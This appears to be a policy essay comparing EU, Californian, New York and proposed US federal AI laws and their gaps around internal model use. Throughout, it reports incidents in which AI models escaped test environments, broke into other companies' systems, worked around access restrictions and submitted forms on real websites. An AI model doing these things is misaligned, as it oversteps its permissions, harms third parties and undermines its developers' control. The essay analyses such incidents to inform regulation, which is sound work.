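| Send the state summaries of internal risk assessments (California, New York) | No | Yes | No |
| Register as a developer (New York) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
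| Assess and reduce systemic risks (EU) | Yes | Disputed | Yes |
| Tell people that they are dealing with AI (EU) | Yes | No, because staff know | Only if it deals with people directly |
| Keep a suicide-prevention protocol (California's companion chatbot law) | Yes | No | No |

The companion app has the most duties and the research agent the fewest. Almost all of the errand agent's duties protect its customers, or protect the public from a catastrophe. If the agent submits a false form on someone else's website, or copies data there that it should have paid for, no duty in the table requires the company to tell the website's owner.

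A regulator might learn of such an event from an incident report, but the legal definitions of an incident cover harm from the companion app better. In the EU, a "serious incident" includes the death of one person, so a suicide linked to a companion app could require a report. Most of SB 53's categories require an injury, a death, or a disaster that kills or seriously hurts more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. If an agent broke into a company's computers but injured nobody, a report might not be required under either law.

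### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was still testing these models, as with the research agent, but they acted on someone else's property, as the errand agent did. OpenAI reported the incident to the public and to the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

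It is unclear whether the EU Act required the report to the AI Office, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, so the report may be less of a success for the Act than it looks. Apart from death and injury, the definition of a serious incident covers disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Only harm to property could plausibly fit this case, and "property" seems to mean physical objects. Legislators wrote the definition for AI systems with a particular purpose and did not change it when they added the rules on general-purpose models. The Commission has since issued guidelines that sensibly count serious cybersecurity breaches as well, but guidelines do not bind the courts.

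OpenAI did not intend to release the model behind most of the attack, so the Act may not have covered it. Another model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was publicly released on 9 July, while the incident was under way. The Institute thinks that Sol's involvement brought the incident under the Act, and that OpenAI's report then had to include the unreleased model too. If so, OpenAI might not have had to report the same break-in if only unreleased models had carried it out. OpenAI did not report an incident in May in which its agents flooded a public registry of software packages.

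SB 53 probably did not require a report on the Hugging Face break-in either. Nobody died or was hurt. One category of reportable incident requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", which the developer has to judge. It is also unclear whether the main model was trained with enough computing power to count as a frontier model under the law.

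The Institute recommends that California require developers to report break-ins by models, escapes from control and theft of unreleased weights, even when no harm follows. The requirement would cover all of a developer's general-purpose models, whatever their size. Tying the duty to observable events would leave companies less room to argue. It would also produce many more reports, and California's Office of Emergency Services would need staff who could tell which ones mattered.

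Anthropic's cases were milder. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes incidents such as its model Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around restrictions to reach data. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies, which Anthropic notified. It also briefed the White House and judged the real-world impact minimal. If that account is accurate, the cases fall well below California's thresholds and probably below Europe's, so the public learned of them because the company chose to publish. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

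An earlier case suggests that even the developer may not know what its models have done. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had left it online. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some records, and the company found the fourth incident, which had happened in January, only in August, while gathering transcripts for the outside evaluator METR. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

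California's 15-day deadline runs from the day a developer discovers an incident. A company that took seven months to notice a reportable incident would still be on time if it reported within 15 days of noticing. This is why the Institute also wants a duty to maintain reasonable detection procedures. SB 53's requirement to summarize internal risk assessments has a similar weakness. It covers "any assessment" the developer makes, so a developer that assesses less has less to report.

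These incidents show that outsiders can sometimes detect what an internal model does, since the victim of a break-in may notice it. But if a research agent made a mistake in the safety tests for the next model, or tampered with them, probably only employees could notice. SB 53 gives some protection to employees who report such problems. The final version of New York's law omits whistleblower protections and the outside audits that earlier drafts required (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*).

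### AI agents under the EU Act

The EU Act is hard to apply to AI agents even after release. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk, because that depends mainly on whether their intended use falls in one of the eight listed areas. The errand agent's intended use falls in none of them, but a customer could ask it to book a train and then rank job applicants, and only the second task would be high-risk.

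The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, consistent and robust, but these standards are hard to apply to a long series of choices that have no single correct answer. Gardhouse and colleagues begin with an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a small office vending machine. Claude sold metal cubes for less than they cost and gave discounts to employees who asked. It also offered to deliver products in person, and when someone pointed out that Claude was a computer program, it tried to contact the company's security team. A later version, at the *Wall Street Journal*, lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. Few of these decisions would have mattered alone, but the losses built up over weeks.

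They argue that the Act assumes a system with clear boundaries, fairly stable risks, and distinct roles for its makers and users. The errand agent fits none of these assumptions well. One company may build the model, another may turn it into an agent, and a customer may give it vague instructions. Each knows only part of what the agent can do, so a duty to pass information along the supply chain may not give anyone a full understanding of it. Enforcement is also divided between national authorities and the AI Office. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but people buy agents largely so they don't have to supervise the work.

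The code of practice deals with some of this better than the Act. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act says relatively little about malicious misuse, while the code requires extensive precautions against it. The Commission can also update a code much more easily than legislators can amend a regulation. But the code is voluntary, and it covers the companies that make the models, not those that build agents with them.

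### Is AI a product?

Leicht's *AI Is Not A Product* argues that product regulation is the wrong starting point for AI because it looks at one harm at a time and so cannot handle trade-offs. The same knowledge and teaching skill that make a model a good tutor for a child can make it useful to a criminal, and a regulator cannot remove one use and keep the other. Groups worried about fraud, pathogens or jobs each push for their own restriction, while no group naturally lobbies for the benefits.

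Leicht sees autonomy as a further problem. Under product law, the user is usually liable for misuse and the maker for defects, but an agent may serve many people at once or act on vague instructions, so it may be unclear who is responsible for its actions. Strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it took care, encourages safety only if the company can reduce the risk.

Product rules also miss effects that no single product causes. If smartphones and social media have damaged teenagers' mental health, blocking the release of any one phone or app would not have prevented it. Leicht adds that product regulation does not apply to models that companies use internally. He would rather regulate what goes into AI, meaning the companies that build it, the computing power and who has access to models. He accepts that this would allow some scams, job losses and crimes that stricter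 rules might prevent.

The strongest reply to these objections is that they apply to a narrow kind of product law, the kind that governs toys and lifts. Medicines are products too, and regulators approve drugs with serious side effects when the benefits are large enough. Drug regulation also starts well before sale. Kwon and Casper point out that American drug companies must submit their plans for human trials to the Food and Drug Administration before the trials begin, and that nuclear plants have government inspectors on site. Similar rules for AI could weigh benefits against harms and cover companies' internal use of their own systems.

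The law professor Gabriel Weil and Andrew Macurdy, a New Jersey legislator, defend liability for harm caused by autonomous AI in an article published by the Institute for Law & AI. If no user or intermediary intended the harm or was careless, they would make the developer pay, however careful it had been. Leicht thinks this could stop companies from releasing agents, since nobody can predict exactly what an agent will do. But a developer can reduce the risk without predicting each action. When Anthropic cut off web access for its evaluations, it ruled out a whole class of accidents without knowing which website would have been affected next.

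Leicht is more persuasive about benefits. Suppose an agent creates $100 of benefit on each errand, of which its maker collects $20, and causes $30 of harm to strangers. It does more good than harm, but a maker that pays for all the harm loses $10 per errand and will withdraw the agent. The maker could charge more if the benefit goes to its customers, so the problem is most serious for uses such as medical research, whose benefits go largely to people who never pay.

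Leicht's alternative does not clearly solve the other problems. Controls on computing power would not have revealed what phones were doing to teenagers, because finding that out takes years of health data. SB 53 and the RAISE Act already do part of what he recommends, since they regulate large developers and their procedures as well as particular releases. Their weaknesses are vague terms, high thresholds and summaries that nobody checks, and a law that was not built around products at all could have the same weaknesses.

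### Where the gaps came from

Kwon and Casper blame product-safety law for lawmakers overlooking internal use of AI. The dates in Europe support that explanation better than the idea that lawmakers were picturing a chatbot that talks to customers. The Commission modelled its 2021 proposal on product laws, under which a company's duties start when it places a product on the market. The Council's negotiating position included the exemption for AI developed solely for scientific research. Officials had drafted both documents before ChatGPT came out.

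Lawmakers' wish to leave research free is another plausible cause. They have good reason not to regulate every laboratory experiment, and New York exempted academic research too. But a company that uses a model to build its successor is doing research and business at once, so a broad research exemption can easily cover both.

Bargaining also helped narrow California's law. An analysis by the California Legislature lists late changes to SB 53 that limited some incident categories to incidents that cause actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The changes also replaced public disclosure of internal risk assessments with the confidential summaries. The earlier version covered more, so legislators had considered internal use and narrowed the duties anyway. The analysis does not record who asked for these changes, though the companies had an obvious interest in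 them.

Legislators added the rules on general-purpose models to a nearly finished bill and kept the old definition of an incident, so the rush to respond to ChatGPT may still have contributed to the gaps in Europe's rules.

However, product-safety law cannot be the whole explanation. The European Community already had such laws in 1990, yet its directive on modified microbes that year applied inside laboratories, which biologists had worried about since the 1970s. By 2021 the best-known harms from AI had come from systems already in use, such as hiring software and face recognition. Earlier prominent uses of AI may therefore have influenced which risks officials noticed, even if the chatbot did not.

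China's 2023 rules on generative AI also leave out purely internal use, which complicates the explanation. China did not copy this gap from European product law, and officials who mainly want to control what the public reads have little reason to regulate a company's private research. But China wrote these rules after ChatGPT came out, so the chatbot may have contributed to the gap.

Successive drafts of each law would be the best evidence for separating these causes. If the narrow wording predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022, ChatGPT did not cause it. If a draft covered internal use and legislators dropped it, the hearings and lobbying records should show whether they were protecting research, giving way to companies or thinking only about consumer products. Laws on frontier models written since 2023 cannot settle the question by themselves, because the legislators all knew about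 ChatGPT.

Lawmakers' response to the incidents of 2026 is another test of whether they overlooked internal models or meant to leave research alone. If they overlooked these models, they should close the gaps fairly quickly now that they have seen what the models can do. If the exemptions were deliberate, they should debate the incidents and keep most of them. California's governor ordered a review of the incident definition about two months after the Hugging Face break-in, which is some evidence of earlier inattention. A legislative vote on whether to amend SB 53 would be much better evidence of which explanation is right.

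## Has AI regulation already moved past the chatbot?

Officials in Washington began to treat AI models as a security problem before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In April, Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model with stronger hacking abilities than any earlier system. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates a "remarkable shift" in the policy debate from that announcement. Until then, the Trump administration had mostly dismissed worries about AI and national security, and its main action on AI safety law had been trying to override state laws.

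### What the government did in 2026

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. According to the law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the order has agencies run classified tests of how well models can attack computer systems and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers may ask whether a model will cross the threshold. If it will, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and they choose those partners with the government. Participation is voluntary, and a clause states that the order creates no compulsory licensing. Agencies had until 1 August to design the details, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026).

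The legal triggers in Europe, California and New York use computing power as a proxy for what a model can do. The order's trigger is a measure of ability, but only of ability in hacking. A model that could help someone grow a dangerous virus but was poor at breaking into computers would fall below the threshold. Officials may be looking for the danger that the best-known model, Mythos, happened to display, as critics accuse lawmakers of doing with the chatbot.

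On 12 June, ten days after the administration disclaimed any licensing requirement, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a notice that one company needs an export licence for a particular item, without any general rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence before it could transfer Mythos or Fable, another of its top models, to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for all users, probably because it had no quick way to tell which users were American. The department lifted the controls at the end of June, and Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reported that Fable was available worldwide again on 1 July. DW reported that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit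 GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

Mayer Brown calls the use of export controls on AI models, and on access to them, unprecedented, but the Commerce Department had controlled exports of commercial encryption since 1996. Existing export law let the department act against a model within days, whereas a new statute would have taken at least months.

It was less clear who was in charge. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). The government did not publish the order (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, 2026). In August, senators asked which laws the administration was relying on and which officials had made the decisions (Gillibrand's office, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026).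 They named seven bodies that might have a role, from the Commerce Department to the National Security Agency. By then the government had a new policy image of AI as a security threat, but no settled policy venue for dealing with it.

In October President Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chairman (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). It adopted a charter on 15 October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The FTC also runs the federal inquiry into companion chatbots, so it now deals with AI both as a consumer product and, jointly with the intelligence services, as a security problem.

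The task force works through a non-binding accord. On 3 December, the task force's chairs and company leaders set deadlines for four of the accord's goals (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026). They are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, and have set dates in January for control standards and reviews by their boards.

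### Proposals from inside the companies

On 28 July, employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development, in case that ever became necessary. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face and Modal Labs. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the day of publication, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported more than 1,200 by the next day.

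Their concern was automated development, in which AI systems build better AI systems. This can happen inside a company before any customer sees a product. OpenAI endorsed the aim in a statement quoted in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The statement accepted that AI might one day speed up its own development so much that the world would need to pace it.

No official signed the letter, so it is weak evidence of how governments see AI. It is better evidence that the people closest to frontier models think release-based rules miss much of the danger. But those people don't all want strict laws. In October, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than a bill already before Congress and thought it might even make stopping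 the release of a dangerous model harder.

Amodei's own proposals a month later, in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, went much further. They included compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. Amodei also suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help to build its successor. The wait would apply to a company's use of its own model, even if the company never sold it.

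### Three bills in Congress

By June, Congress had a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have stopped states for three years from regulating the development of AI models specifically, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock considered it the best federal framework yet on frontier safety, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode state law. Seven weeks after the draft appeared, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced its frontier provisions separately as the FRONTIER Act. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* praised the speed. In September, a Senate draft again combined a power to block unsafe models with an override of state laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

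By December there were three serious proposals, none of which would override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how they decide which companies are covered and in what those companies must do.

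| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training with more than 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for bigger companies (July version) | Releasing an advanced model | Using a frontier model, inside or outside the company |
| Main duty | Safety framework, incident reports, outside checks | Approval before release | Government safety standards and tests |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
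| Status on 4 December | Trahan has revised the July bill, without Obernolte as co-sponsor so far | Senator Adam Schiff introduced it on 3 December | Discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican |

The July version of the FRONTIER Act bases a company's duties on both the computing power used to train its models and the company's size. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (2026) describes three tiers. Any company that trained a model above the computing threshold would have to report on each new model when deploying it, and report critical safety incidents. Such a company with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. A company with revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion would need a licensed private organisation to assess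 its safeguards continuously.

The Commerce Secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That power would extend to a company's internal use of its models, according to the LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. The revised version keeps a power to block models but sets no binding federal safety standards, which makes it the least prescriptive of the three.

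Hashim and colleagues rate the SAFE AI Act strongest. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to limit how fast their models' abilities grow and to maintain human oversight. In effect, CAISI could ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. That would give some protection to people whom existing law mostly leaves out, such as the owner of a website on which an errand agent files a false form.

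Most of the SAFE AI Act, apart from the Commerce Secretary's emergency powers, would take effect 18 months after enactment. If the President signed it in January 2027, companies would not face most of its duties until July 2028. By 19 November, its sponsors had published only an outline, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Sara Jacobs, 2026), and were still seeking advice on the text. AI bills have also been stalling in the House. As of mid-September, none of the 11 that cleared committee over the summer had reached the floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

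### Was there any lock-in?

These events may mean that the chatbot never settled how regulators see AI. A presidential order made hacking ability the test for government attention three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, whereas Congress took eight years just to end the state monopoly over nuclear technology. Changing course was also easy. On the first day of his second term, President Trump revoked a Biden-era rule requiring developers to share safety information on their most powerful models. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes how he brought back a similar but voluntary version seventeen months later.

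The Biden-era rule both supports and complicates this reading. If regulators had first seen AI as a chatbot, such a rule should not have existed so early. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how, soon after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI was calling for licences for powerful models, the EU was hurrying to change its AI Act, and governments were meeting for a first AI Safety Summit. Officials lost interest as fear of overregulation grew, then regained it after Mythos. Because attention to frontier models has risen and fallen, 2026 was less of a shift away from chatbots than it looks.

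A quick change doesn't rule out lock-in under every definition. David's definition allows a locked-in system to change after an outside shock, and a model with unprecedented hacking abilities, followed by real break-ins, is a fairly large shock. Baumgartner and Jones would also expect an abrupt change once AI had a new image. The best evidence against lock-in is the Biden-era rule, because it came without any comparable shock.

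The new framing could be dropped as easily as it was adopted, because most of what the federal government did about AI in 2026 was an executive order, a letter to one company and a voluntary accord. A president can undo all of these without Congress.

### Two tracks, and a count of the laws

Another reading is that AI regulation has split, with rules on chatbots becoming law while rules on frontier models remain bills and executive action. Some campaigners already treat the two subjects separately. In September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding standards and independent tests of advanced models before deployment, "both internally and externally". They mentioned safety rules for children who use chatbots only among other measures worth attention, though Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, signed the letter.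 The House passed its children's online safety package, which includes provisions on chatbots, in June, while the AI bills that Saxena counted were waiting.

A rough test is to count every American law that a president or governor signed between 1 January 2023 and 5 December 2026 and that imposes duties on private parties because of AI. The count excludes laws on the government's own use of AI, such as the AI provisions for the military and intelligence agencies in the defence act mentioned in Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Each law appears once, grouped by what makes a company subject to it, and an amending law counts separately only if it adds new duties.

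| Trigger | Federal laws | State laws |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | None | At least 18, in 15 states |
| Other use of AI | At least 1 | Dozens |
| Model capability, measured by computing | None | 3 (California, New York, Illinois) |
| Internal use by itself | None | None |

The one federal law is the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, the only enacted law in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2025). It covers intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones. Congress does not appear to have passed any chatbot or frontier bill since. The list of state laws on frontier models comes from AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and the chatbot figure comes from the Future of Privacy Forum's tracker plus two laws signed later. The state figure for other uses is rough. States have passed dozens of laws on deepfakes alone, and an exact total would require deciding how much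 a law on fraud, elections or hiring must deal with AI to count.

The count partly supports the two-track reading. Chatbot laws outnumber frontier laws 18 to 3, but one of the three states with a frontier law is home to most of the leading companies. Neither kind of law has passed at the federal level, so the divide between Washington and the states is clearer than the one between frontier models and chatbots. The EU's AI Act has duties for both, and counting it as one of each would make the ratio 19 to 4, or just under five to one.

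Deepfakes and other uses account for more AI statutes than chatbots do. Chatbot laws stand out for how quickly they spread from state to state in 2026, when only Illinois added a law on frontier models.

California's and New York's laws impose some duties about internal use, but most of these duties apply only to companies that cross the thresholds for computing and revenue. No American law yet applies simply because a company is using a powerful AI system in its own work.

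### Does release still decide what gets checked?

Regulators may have changed which risks they look for while still focusing on products. Most of the federal action of 2026 fits this reading. The 30 days in the June order are counted back from a release to partners. When the government worried about GPT-5.6, it asked OpenAI to restrict who received the model. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, which Hashim and colleagues describe as putting the administration's current approach into law.

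OpenAI's own plan for federal regulation also centres on a check before release. The reviewers in the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) point out that the strength of this check depends on whether CAISI has enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. They suggest that the government might do the tests itself, since there are only about five frontier laboratories. Even with enough staff, the check would not cover what a model does in the months beforehand.

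Most of the evidence on the other side is in the bills. The SAFE AI Act would have the government test models before both internal deployment and release, and the July version of the FRONTIER Act would require larger companies to report catastrophic risks from internal use. The July break-ins were hard to miss, and the sponsors clearly know about the gap.

The export letter to Anthropic is an odd case because it did restrict use inside the company. Foreign employees could not use Mythos or Fable without a licence, but an American in the same office could have used Mythos to do the same work. The only reason the letter covered internal use is that export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export. It would have done nothing about a model that misbehaved while an American was running it.

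The evidence for the product reading is stronger than for the other two when applied to the rules in force. The reading fits officials' fears less well, because their list of risks now includes hacking and loss of control. If Congress passes the SAFE AI Act in roughly its present form, the product reading will be wrong about the law too.

### Rules that are easier to change

How long release stays the trigger depends partly on how easy that rule is to change. Lawmakers can make rules easier to revise in several ways.

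A review clause requires officials to reconsider a law by a fixed date. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, including those of a frontier model and a large developer. This brings the subject up every year even when no scandal has drawn attention to it, but the legislature can ignore the advice. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in carrying out SB 53 matter beyond the state. One reason is that other lawmakers copy the law. The July version of the FRONTIER Act uses the same computing threshold and much the same measures of catastrophe. Such copying, which has nothing to do with chatbots, can fix a definition across a whole country before anyone has tested it.

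A delegated power lets an agency change part of a law without a new statute. The European Commission can alter the AI Act's computing threshold for systemic risk, and New York's new AI office can write rules. Such a power helps less if it works in only one direction. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let a new official raise the act's thresholds for computing, revenue and spending, but its summary mentions no power to lower them. Without that power, the official could release companies from the law as training runs grew, but could not respond if training became more efficient. If developers in 2028 could match a 2026 model with a tenth of the computing, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would need only 10²⁵, and would fall below a threshold that the official could not lower.

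Expiry dates, by contrast, make a rule lapse unless someone renews it. Under the same bill, a provisional emergency order would end after 45 days and a final order after 90, and the Secretary would need new findings to renew a final order. The Great American AI Act's override of state law was also limited to three years.

Legislators can also require companies to write their own safety plans and follow them, as the state laws on frontier AI do. AEI, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. A company can update its plan in a week, but it also decides what the plan contains unless someone sets a minimum.

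| Device | Example | Used by early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Review clause | SB 53's yearly advice on definitions | No, the first is due by 1 January 2027 |
| Delegated power | The Commission's power over the EU threshold | Apparently not |
| Expiry date | Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act | No, only in a bill |
| Plans written by companies | Frameworks under SB 53 | Yes, since January 2026 |
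| Ordinary amendment | New York's rewriting of the RAISE Act, Europe's delay of its high-risk rules | Yes, several times |

Legislatures have so far made nearly all the revisions, sometimes before a law took effect. This is some evidence against lock-in, but the laws are very new, and few companies or agencies have spent much on adapting to them.

Regulating companies instead of products would probably do the most to make the rules depend less on whether a model is released. A company's duties would then continue as its models change from day to day, whether or not customers ever see them. SB 53 and the July version of the FRONTIER Act both partly do this, but they also use revenue, which comes mostly from sales, to decide which companies count as large. Under the July bill, a laboratory that had spent $5 billion on powerful research models and earned $40 million would be in the lowest tier,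 and would not have to publish a safety framework or undergo a yearly audit. A competitor with the same models and a popular chatbot would have to do both. A threshold based only on spending would give both companies the same duties.
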